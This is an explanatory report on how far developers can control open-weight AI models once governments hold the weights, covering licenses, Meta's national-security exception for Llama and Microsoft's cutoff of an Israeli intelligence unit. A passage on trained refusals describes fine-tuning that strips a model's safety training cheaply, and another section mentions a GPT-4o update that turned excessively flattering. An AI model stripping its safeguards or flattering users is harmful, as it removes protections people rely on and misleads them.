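# Open-weight AI models in government use and the limits of developer control

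## How a developer controls a hosted model, and what changes when it gives out the weights

Anyone may download an open-weight AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A government agency can then run the model on its own machines, and the developer, the company that trained it, has far less say over how the agency uses it than over how an ordinary customer does. Developers attach conditions to their models, including some on weapons and surveillance. Governments do not like taking conditions from suppliers, as the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) showed.

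### Weights, and what it takes to run them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored in one or more files. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) puts its size at 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, but running it takes a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The developer pays for training once, and each further copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the first.

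To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, passes those numbers through the weights and turns the output back into text, a fragment at a time. None of these steps needs a connection to the developer, so the model can run on an air-gapped network, one with no link to the internet or any less secure network.

Bigger models are harder to run. In a conversation published as Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute AI2, guessed off the cuff that an open model with two trillion parameters would need about eighty servers full of H100s, at $100,000 a day, plus people who know how to build the surrounding tools. If he is roughly right, a defense ministry could afford to run such a model, but most hobbyists and many companies could not.

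A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, and closed otherwise. A model is hosted if it runs on servers of the developer or a cloud partner and the customer uses it over a network without ever receiving the weights. Closed models are usually hosted, but open-weight models can be too. When a cloud company hosts another developer's open-weight model, the cloud company has the controls instead of the developer. Lambert points out that a developer could also sell a closed model for installation on the customer's premises, given the right protection for its intellectual property. Control therefore depends on custody, meaning who has physical and administrative charge of the machines that store and run a given copy of the model.

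"Open source" is mostly the wrong term here. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, up to weights, data and code that anyone may use without restriction. Meta's Llama models fall in the middle, because Meta publishes the weights but withholds the training code and puts restrictions in the license. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) divides the same range into just two categories, hosted and open. A developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down if the model is hosted, but can do none of these things if it is open. This division is correct but a bit coarse, because a developer also exerts control through contracts and the training of the model itself, and both can still have an effect after the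 weights are downloaded.

### The means of control, one by one

The developer's bluntest control is closing a customer's account. A hosted service checks the customer's credentials when a request arrives, so if the developer cancels them, the next request fails. A milder control is the rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer may send. Both depend on the developer holding the weights and the customer reaching the model over a network. Neither has an equivalent for a copy on the customer's own machines, which can run without connecting to the developer or anyone else.

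OpenAI acknowledged this when it released gpt-oss, writing that once the weights are out, determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access." OpenAI had criminals and similar users in mind, but the same limits apply to anyone with a copy, including an army. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users. But removal does not affect existing copies, and an agency with the file on its own disks might not notice it.

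Hosting a model produces usage logs almost automatically, because every request passes through the host's machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how a developer that hosts its model can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, and enforce its usage policy, which lists the uses it forbids. A government running its own copy may well keep logs too, and probably should for its own reasons, but it decides what to record and who reads it. A developer's ability to use logs therefore depends first on hosting the model, and then on the contract, since a host that has promised not to look at what its customers store or type cannot use the records it holds.

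Input and output filters are programs, separate from the model's weights, that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and block what they classify as harmful. Casper and colleagues consider them well worth releasing alongside an open model, but trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. OpenAI warned gpt-oss users that some would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself. Once a model runs on the customer's machines, the customer chooses whether to filter. An integrator (a contractor that adapts a model and runs it for an agency) may add filters, but they will enforce the agency's or the integrator's rules rather than the developer's.

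A developer also needs custody of the weights to force an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not take back. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix.

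A customer may see that as an advantage. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published by the think tank CSIS in 2024, mentions that the performance of closed models had drifted over time, which is a problem for anyone who has built a military system on one. A copy the customer holds stays the same, including its faults, until the customer changes it. It also cannot suddenly become stricter because the developer has revised its policy.

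Contract terms still apply after a customer downloads the weights, at least on paper, even though the developer no longer controls access to the model. Enforcing them depends on the law and on somebody discovering a breach. The gpt-oss models, for example, come with a usage policy and Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software license. If a hosted customer breaks the terms, the developer can stop the service and argue afterwards. When the customer has its own copy, the developer must first learn of the breach without the help of logs, then go to court or simply complain. Developers can also loosen their terms, as Meta did in 2024 when it allowed national-security use of Llama.

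Trained refusals, in which the model declines a request, differ from the other controls because they are in the weights. Every copy includes them, and they don't depend on a network, a contract or continuing goodwill. On the day of download, they work about as well as they would on a hosted service. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b was roughly level with o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, at resisting known tricks for getting around refusals.

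Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on new examples, can cheaply remove its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous an altered copy could become by training the model further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, a method it had found could be highly effective. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous.

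Researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold. But Toh and Jain observe that the provider of such a service can detect the attempt and revoke the fine-tuned model.

Whoever runs an open-weight model gains some control without retraining it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank a "system" message above instructions from the builder of an application, and those above instructions from the user. It intended this ranking to let operators and application builders set guardrails at their own levels. The host controls the top level on a hosted service, so when an agency runs the model on its own machines, the agency or its integrator controls that level instead of the developer. The models follow the ranking imperfectly, and both generally did worse than o4-mini on tests of it.

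### A working cutoff: Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft used account termination against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, cutting off cloud storage and AI tools. Microsoft was not withdrawing one particular model, but the mechanism is the same, and the case is unusually well documented.

According to Lawfare's summary of an investigation by The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, the unit began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in 2022, after concluding that its own infrastructure could not handle the load. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The Guardian published the investigation on August 6, and Microsoft announced a review on August 15.

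On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services to a unit" within Israel's defense ministry. These were specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) described the company as still a key supplier to the Israeli military.

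Microsoft investigated without looking at the content on its servers, because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. They found evidence of storage use in the Netherlands and use of AI services, which supported parts of the press account. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what to look for, but it could then check their account against its own records. It would have had no such records if the unit had run everything on its own machines.

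The unit appears to have moved the surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft cut off its access, according to the Guardian report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Unnamed intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the paper's questions. The military later said that it had foreseen the cutoff and backed up its data, and that no security damage followed, according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*. A radio correspondent reported that the unit was still operating.

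Microsoft stopped the services and needed nobody's permission to do so. Israel Hayom reported that the unit lost large-scale data processing, including AI-powered analysis, and that moving to another provider would take time. But fifty days passed between the article and the cutoff, and a customer can move its own data elsewhere in much less time than that. It cannot take the rented service with it, including the weights if the model is closed. A cutoff like this therefore imposes delay and expense on a customer that can switch to another provider. If the unit had done its analysis with open-weight models on its own machines, Microsoft could not have imposed even that delay and expense on this part of the work.

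Microsoft's later changes were mostly about knowing its customers better. It brought in an outside law firm for part of the fact-finding, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company announced periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national-security policies and how it applies them, and that it said it saw room for closer checks in conflict zones.

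### The same controls from the customer's side

Each of these controls gives someone outside a government a way to interrupt its work. CSIS argued in 2024 that if the Pentagon ran open models on its own infrastructure, it might not need to certify an outside developer, and it could have contractors compete to retune a model as conditions changed, which the developer of a closed model is unlikely to permit. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who was Lambert's guest in the Interconnects conversation, said foreign officials had told him, in effect, that they feared an American president would one day get angry with their country and order the US models behind its public services switched off. Ball calls open weights "the insurance policy" against that kind of power, though he expects open models to have a bleak few years commercially.

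Giving a government customer a copy of the weights protects the customer but reduces the developer's control, even when the developer has good reasons for its conditions. What can the developer still restrict or stop once the government has that copy?

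## Meta's 2024 decision to allow national-security use of Llama

Meta had tried to keep Llama out of military work by forbidding it in its usage policy. On November 4, 2024, the company lifted that ban for the US government. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the private companies supporting them.

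Clegg named fourteen partners. Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Leidos and Booz Allen are defense contractors, while Palantir, Scale AI, Databricks and Snowflake sell data and AI software. The rest are cloud companies and consultancies: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte.

Most of the uses Clegg cited were office or maintenance work. Oracle was building a tool to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using Llama to generate code, analyze data and improve business processes. Scale AI's project was much closer to combat, fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities." That work produced a model called Defense Llama. Clegg also suggested using Llama to track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defenses, but did not mention weapons.

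Some of this work had started before the announcement. Lockheed Martin (2024) said the same day that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, an on-premises tool for processing large amounts of data, and that more than 40,000 employees were already using it. Either Meta had given permission privately, or the companies did not count office work at an arms maker as military use.

### The text of the ban

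Meta had already banned military use before Llama 3, in its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google employees protested in 2018 against a government contract for Project Maven, an AI-assisted intelligence platform. Google withdrew, and many AI developers later forbade military use of their models.

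Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to assist activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage." The same line prohibits anything subject to ITAR, the US export rules for military goods. Separate lines forbid weapon development and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery.

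The scope of the ban on military use is unclear. One could read it as covering only military uses that might get somebody hurt, in which case condensing repair manuals would probably be allowed. Meta seems to read the neighboring ban on infrastructure use more strictly. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* rules out using Llama to manage a city's electric grid but lets infrastructure operators use it for unrelated work. If the military ban works the same way, Lockheed Martin could use Llama for payroll without an exception, but Scale AI would need one to use it for planning operations.

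The military clause in Meta's acceptable use policy hardly changed between Llama versions. Diffchecker's *llama 3.1 AUP* compares the Llama 3 and 3.1 policies, and the clause differs only in the model's name. Meta released Llama 3.2 on September 25, 2024, and its *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* adds activities subject to two US laws on biological and chemical weapons to the clause.

Meta's next policy did not reflect the November announcement. Llama 3.3 came out a month later, on December 6, 2024, and its policy, printed in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, repeats the longer ban and makes no exception for any government. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which accompanied the models of April 2025, does the same. In August 2026 the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still had the original ban.

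Meta waived the ban by announcement for the governments and contractors it had chosen. It never rewrote the ban, which stayed in place for everyone else.

Clegg did not mention the usage policy, but reporters made the connection. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described Meta as having "granted approval," and Deccan Herald called the move an exception to the policy. The closest thing to a published procedure is in Meta's FAQ, where the company invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits their intended use. Meta considers these requests "on a case-by-case basis." The fourteen partners may well have letters or contracts that specify what they can do, but an agency without one has only a blog post to rely on.

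Clegg did not say in the post whether the permission covered weapon development or operating vehicles and heavy machinery. The policy forbids these uses separately, and an army would soon want them. Llama 3.2's policy also added a clause against circumventing or removing safety measures, which is roughly what a contractor has to do to stop a model from refusing military questions. Scale AI built Defense Llama from Llama 3, whose policy has no such clause, but anyone starting from a later Llama would need to know whether Meta had waived that clause too.

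### What Meta kept

On paper, Meta kept the right to terminate a license. Its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates the usage policy and lets Meta end the agreement if the user breaches any term. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. The Llama 3.3 license and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) have the same clause.

Meta can terminate a Llama license only if the user breaches it, not simply because Meta has changed its mind. The license also ends automatically if the user sues Meta over intellectual property in Llama. An agency that does what Meta has publicly allowed is not obviously in breach, so Meta would presumably have to withdraw its permission before it could terminate the license. Clegg did not say whether Meta could withdraw it, or on what grounds.

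Neither the licenses nor Clegg's post requires an agency to report how it uses Llama. The policies include an email address for reporting violations, but it helps only if someone who knows about a violation writes to it. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what users type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, unless users send or publish it.

Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to do so ethically and in accordance with international law. He pointed to the principles in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, to which the United States and many of its allies have committed. This is something like a condition, but it leaves governments to judge whether they are meeting it.

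Anthropic made a more limited exception the same month, opening its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies through a platform built by Palantir and hosted by Amazon Web Services. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Anthropic still prohibited using Claude to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks. Meta published no comparable list of uses still prohibited for the agencies it had allowed to use Llama.

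The license terms that still clearly apply to a military user mostly protect Meta. The company supplies Llama "as is," without warranties, and users must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

### Meta's reasons and the Chinese precedent

Clegg's main argument was that if American agencies and companies adopted Llama widely, the world would be more likely to build on an American AI standard, backed by American commitments to openness and accountability. He expected a global open standard for AI to emerge, as Linux and Android had in software, whether or not the United States took part. China and other competitors were investing heavily in their own open models.

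Meta also had commercial reasons for the decision. According to Deccan Herald, the company had lagged some of its rivals in AI and had opened its models to catch up. Users had downloaded them more than 350 million times by August 2024. Two people with knowledge of the company told reporters that its executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI. Having the Pentagon as a user would presumably reduce that risk by giving part of the government a reason to oppose restrictions.

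A few days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) doubted that Meta was reacting to this report, because it could hardly have assembled so many partners in a couple of days, but thought Meta was partly motivated by the kind of response the report had received in Washington. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the Chinese tool as a reason for export controls on American AI.

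Meta replied that it had not authorized the Chinese military to use Llama. It also called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant," given that China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States and releasing its own open models. This is a fair point about that model, which was small and a year old, and Meyer found it unclear whether anyone was using the tool. But it does not address McCaul's larger worry about later models.

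Clegg's talk of an open standard also annoyed people who had been using the term "open source" for decades. The Open Source Initiative had just published a definition of open-source AI that Llama did not meet, partly because of its use restrictions. Exempting selected governments from one of those restrictions did not make Llama compliant, because the definition requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose.

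### The critics' case

The AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of the AI industry, had set out its objections in October, before Meta's announcement. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that debate about dangerous uses of AI had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, crowding out discussion of how militaries were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They also argued that nobody had a reliable way to keep commercial models from contributing to such work. On this view, Meta's exception officially permitted uses that its policy could not have prevented anyway, but that does not count in the exception's favor.

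Digital Watch's *Meta supports national security with Llama AI for US agencies* reported two more practical objections. AI Now had warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in the data, which might expose sensitive information. Other critics argued that models produce too many false outputs for military use. Meta replied that open AI can speed up research and improve security. The company has long held that AI gets safer when millions of people can examine it. That argument addresses the worry about vulnerabilities but not the complaint about false outputs, which Clegg's post does not discuss.

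Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, later made the accuracy complaint much more forcefully, during the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Khlaaf argued that generative AI fabricates outputs and is often only about 50% accurate, so debating companies' "red lines" distracts from whether anyone should use it for targeting at all. If that is right, Meta's ban on military use was a good rule for a reason that had little to do with Meta's values. But accuracy varies greatly by model and task, and the objection is much stronger against picking targets than against summarizing maintenance documents for a technician who will inspect the aircraft anyway.

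AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) raised a different complaint, that the decision posed a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Clegg had credited "thousands of developers around the world" with making open-source products better. Some of them presumably did that work while the policy ruled out military use, and nobody asked them about the change. Meta defended the new uses as "responsible and ethical" and said they supported the security and prosperity of the United States. Developers in other countries, such as Brazil or Indonesia, might not find that defense very persuasive.

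### The extension to allies

Meta soon widened the exception beyond the United States. In November 2024 a spokesperson said the company would share Llama with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, confirmed that these countries and their private-sector partners had been able to use Llama for national-security purposes since late 2024. He also announced that Meta was extending access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. Galvin (2025) reported the extension on September 23, 2025.

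Poland, Israel and Ukraine are on neither list, so their armies appear to remain under the ban. Kaplan wrote that Meta was taking a "step-by-step approach" and would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government," which left the decision with Meta but gave Washington a say in it.

The Llama 4 policy complicates the European extension. Besides banning military use, it withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. A French defense contractor would therefore need Meta to waive both restrictions, and Kaplan mentioned neither. The second restriction might not apply to a French ministry, since it isn't a company.

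Kaplan was more specific than Clegg about why governments would want Llama. They can download it and run it without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider. They can also fine-tune it on secret data, host it at various levels of classification and put specialized versions on devices in the field. Meta was promoting Llama for qualities that also reduce its own control over the model. Kaplan's example of military use was more modest. A pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command used AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs.

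### The General Services Administration's arrangement

That same week, on September 22, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, announced that it had added Llama to OneGov, a program that spares agencies from negotiating with each supplier separately (GSA, 2025). OneGov deals usually concern price and terms, but Llama was already free, so GSA instead checked that the model met federal requirements and arranged consistent access to it across the government.

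GSA said Llama let agencies "retain full control over data processing and storage" and "reduce reliance on closed providers." The first claim is true if an agency runs Llama on its own machines, but less so if it uses a copy hosted by Amazon or Microsoft, two of the hosts Clegg had listed.

Llama gave agencies another option alongside closed models, and perhaps some bargaining power. HSToday's *GSA Secures Meta Llama AI Agreement for Federal Government Use* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the companies that already had OneGov deals.

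GSA's announcement did not mention the usage policy, which also matters to civilian agencies. The policy bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, which would affect an agency that runs dams or power lines. Meta's national-security exception might not cover such an agency.

### Llama in government by late 2026

Llama has not become the US military's main AI model. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave a set of AI awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Its general-purpose AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise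 genAI portal*).

A portal for office staff is a poor measure of Llama's use, though. The case for open weights was always strongest on classified networks and field devices, where agencies and contractors have little reason to publish figures. Llama may be more common there than the news suggests, but outsiders, including Meta, can't really tell.

In August 2026, the latest Llama on Meta's developer site was still Llama 4, from April 2025, and the company's newer models were called Muse. After a period of mixing open and closed releases, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on August 10. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its license as Apache 2.0, the same permissive license that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the advocacy group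 OpenUK, calling the licensing "markedly different from Llama." Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so an army needs no exception to run Muse Glimmer, even if its country was never on Meta's lists.

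## Whether a license can stop a government that has the weights

Muse Glimmer's license leaves Meta almost nothing to enforce. The older Llama licenses leave it more, so they are a better test of whether legal terms can stop a government from using a model, as closing its account does on a hosted service. If a government breaks a term, the developer has to find out and end the license. If the government keeps using the model, a court has to order it to stop, or make it pay enough that it would rather stop.

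### The terms of four licenses

Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have each released models that an agency can run on its own machines, but under quite different terms.

| License | Limits on use | How the license can end | Power to restrict use remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License (2025) | Usage policy, including the ban on military use | Meta may end it for any breach, and the user must then delete the model | None |
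| Nvidia Open Model License (2025), used for many Nemotron models | Nvidia's "Trustworthy AI" terms | Automatically, if the user strips out guardrails without a similar replacement, or sues over copyright or patents in the model | None |
| Gemma Terms of Use (before Gemma 4) | A list of prohibited uses | Google may end it for a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Gemma 4) | None | The copyright license is irrevocable; the patent license ends if the user brings a patent suit over the model | None |

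Only Meta bans military use itself. Google's list of banned uses for the older Gemma models covers things like promoting violence and getting around safety filters. An army might do these things, but it could also use the models without doing them.

The older Gemma terms contain the strongest power of the four, Google's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. Google could use it against an agency running Gemma on Google's cloud, but not against one running its own copy. Google gave up this power for its newer models in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

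Nvidia's clause on guardrails looks more useful against a defense user, since an integrator will often want to train out a model's refusals. But the license allows this if the integrator adds a similar guardrail "appropriate" for its use case, and the integrator could argue that a filter written for an army qualifies. The same license lets Nvidia change the terms to comply with new laws or regulations, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. This is the closest any of the four licenses comes to a legal recall, though it depends on a new law or regulation. Nvidia dropped the guardrail clause from the license it adopted for Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026.

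OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss is only a few lines long and requires little more than that users obey the law. An army that obeys the law can hardly breach it, so OpenAI would have little basis to begin enforcement.

### Breach and discovery

An agency can only break an agreement it has made. Under Meta's Llama 4 license, a user accepts the terms by clicking a button or simply by using the model, and anyone accepting for an employer needs legal authority to bind it. Few people in the federal government have that authority, and an engineer who downloads a model is probably not one of them. An agency could therefore argue that it never agreed to the terms. It might not want to, though, because the license also gives it permission to copy the model.

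When an agency gets Llama from an integrator rather than directly from Meta, the integrator must pass on a copy of the license. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service bind at most the parties who deal with the AI company. They expect that developers will often have no valid contract with the people they want to sue.

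Given Meta's exception, the license matters mainly for uses outside it and for governments Meta never listed.

The developer also has to find out that a government has broken the license. The Llama 4 license helps a little, because anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name and display "Built with Llama." (The Llama 3 license had a similar naming rule, which Defense Llama's name doesn't strictly follow, presumably with Meta's permission.) An agency that doesn't distribute its model doesn't have to follow the naming rule. If the model ran on a classified network, Meta would have to rely on a leak or a contractor's publicity to learn about it.

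Developers have been slow to act even on breaches that anyone could find. Henderson and Lemley give the example of open image generators. Almost all of their licenses forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, but people constantly used the models for this, and some ran websites for the purpose. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of several such sites in August 2024. No developer had done so, and as of late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court to enforce any responsible-use term. Developers that did not sue these site owners seem unlikely to sue the Pentagon.

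### Ending the license

An agency with its own copy of Llama could ignore a termination notice from Meta, but the notice might still matter in court. American law distinguishes between conditions and covenants in a copyright license. A user who breaks a condition is outside the license, so further copying infringes the copyright, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley explain that a limit counts as a condition only if it is tied directly to the grant of copyright, and one federal appeals court has looked for a connection between the limit and the rights that copyright gives the owner. A limit on the number of copies has such a connection, but a ban on warfare does not obviously have one, so a developer that sued over military use alone might have only a contract claim.

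Termination could change that by removing the permission to copy. American courts have treated loading software into a computer's memory as making a copy, so an agency that kept running Llama after termination would arguably infringe every time it started the model.

If a federal agency bought the software, procurement rules limit how the supplier can enforce its license. In 2018 the General Services Administration adopted a standard clause that overrides many terms in commercial software agreements. Under the clause, a supplier may not unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency is in breach must bring a claim under the federal Contract Disputes Act and keep performing in the meantime. The clause also rules out court orders against the government unless a statute explicitly provides for them.

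A separate clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government purchasing, makes open-ended promises to indemnify unenforceable against the government, because an agency may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The clause would apply to the indemnity in Meta's license, at least for a purchased copy.

Both clauses take effect as part of a contract for goods or services. A free download normally comes with no such contract, so the clauses do not seem to apply to it. Even among purchases, the General Services Administration's clause applies only to orders under its own contracts, which include some but not all of what the Pentagon buys. An agency could negotiate similar terms for a free product, as the government did years ago with social media companies whose standard terms it could not accept.

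On paper, Meta can therefore terminate the license of an agency that downloaded Llama for free more easily than a software company can terminate the license of an agency that paid. An agency that wants protection against termination may be better off buying the model through an integrator. But Meta is not a party to the federal contract, so it could still terminate the integrator's own license. The integrator would then owe the agency a service that Meta had told it to stop providing.

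### Whether anyone owns the weights

Terminating the license takes away the agency's permission to copy the weights, which matters only if the agency needed permission. Henderson and Lemley think it probably didn't, because copyright probably doesn't protect weights.

Henderson and Lemley's first reason is that American copyright protects only what a human being has created. In 2023 the Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without human creative input, and it compared prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. They apply the comparison to training, where people choose the data and the methods but an automated, partly random process sets the model's billions of numbers. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement of a human author in March 2025, though the case was about a picture.

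Their second reason is that weights are functional. Copyright does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, however it is written down, and a model's weights are more or less a recipe for turning inputs into outputs.

The best reply compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. A program called a compiler produces object code from source code that programmers write. Copying object code infringes copyright, even though no human wrote the digits one by one and hardly anyone can read them. An agency that downloads a model copies the whole file in much the same way. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code inherits the author's expression because it is a translation of something a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

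This answer is good, but it may understate how much people shape a model during training. A developer can spend months selecting data and writing examples of how the model should respond, and researchers have trained models to take particular political viewpoints. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this control but consider it at least as abstract as prompting. A judge might disagree, particularly if the developer wrote much of the later training material. But the developer would still have to show that its creative choices are reflected in the weights, and there is no settled way to do that.

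Developers could also try a less direct claim:

- They might say the weights are a compilation of the training data. But they don't own most of that data, they collect and filter it largely by automatic means, and the United States has no separate right in databases.
- They might train a model to memorize text that they do own, then argue that copying the model copies the text. Authors already make this argument against AI companies, which deny in court that their models are stores of other people's work.
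- They might rely on the human-written code they release with the weights. This code probably does have copyright, but an engineer with the weights can usually write a replacement without much trouble.

A developer can also sue for breach of contract instead of copyright infringement. It would need to show that the agency agreed to the terms, and some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley say it is uncertain whether the terms are enforceable, and advise policymakers not to rely on them until someone brings a test case.

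They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. California has tried combining legislation with license terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees keep a feature that marks AI-generated content, and to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes that duty, so it does not depend on whether anyone owns the weights. But a state legislature generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so a similar law on military use would have to come from Congress.

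### Money, but no order to stop

Even if a court accepts that copyright protects the weights and that a federal agency infringed it, the developer cannot ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, against the United States. It could ask for one against a private company.

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress gave limited consent for copyright claims in 28 U.S.C. 1498(b). Under that section, the "exclusive action" for infringement by the government is a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation," so the copyright owner can get money for the use but cannot prevent it. The owner must generally sue within three years of the infringement. The section does not cover claims that arise in a foreign country, and an army may well do some of its computing abroad.

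The same rule protects a contractor or subcontractor that acts for the government with its authorization or consent. If Meta sued an integrator for copyright infringement over such work in an ordinary federal court, the integrator could expect outright dismissal, according to the law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026). The protection does not extend to the integrator's commercial business, and the section does not mention breach of contract. An integrator that knowingly accepted Meta's license is probably Meta's best target, because it is a private company, can't claim the government's immunity so easily, and may want to stay on good terms with Meta. It could still raise the other objections to the contract.

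A contract suit against the government itself would not help much. The developer would usually have to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and a developer that gave its model away would struggle to show a financial loss. The Llama license sends all disputes to the courts of California, but a private license cannot give those courts jurisdiction over the United States.

### Bitmanagement Software v. United States

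The Navy's dispute with Bitmanagement, a German software company, shows what compensation can amount to. Bitmanagement made BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional graphics. The Navy used it with its own platform to let staff look around virtual models of naval bases.

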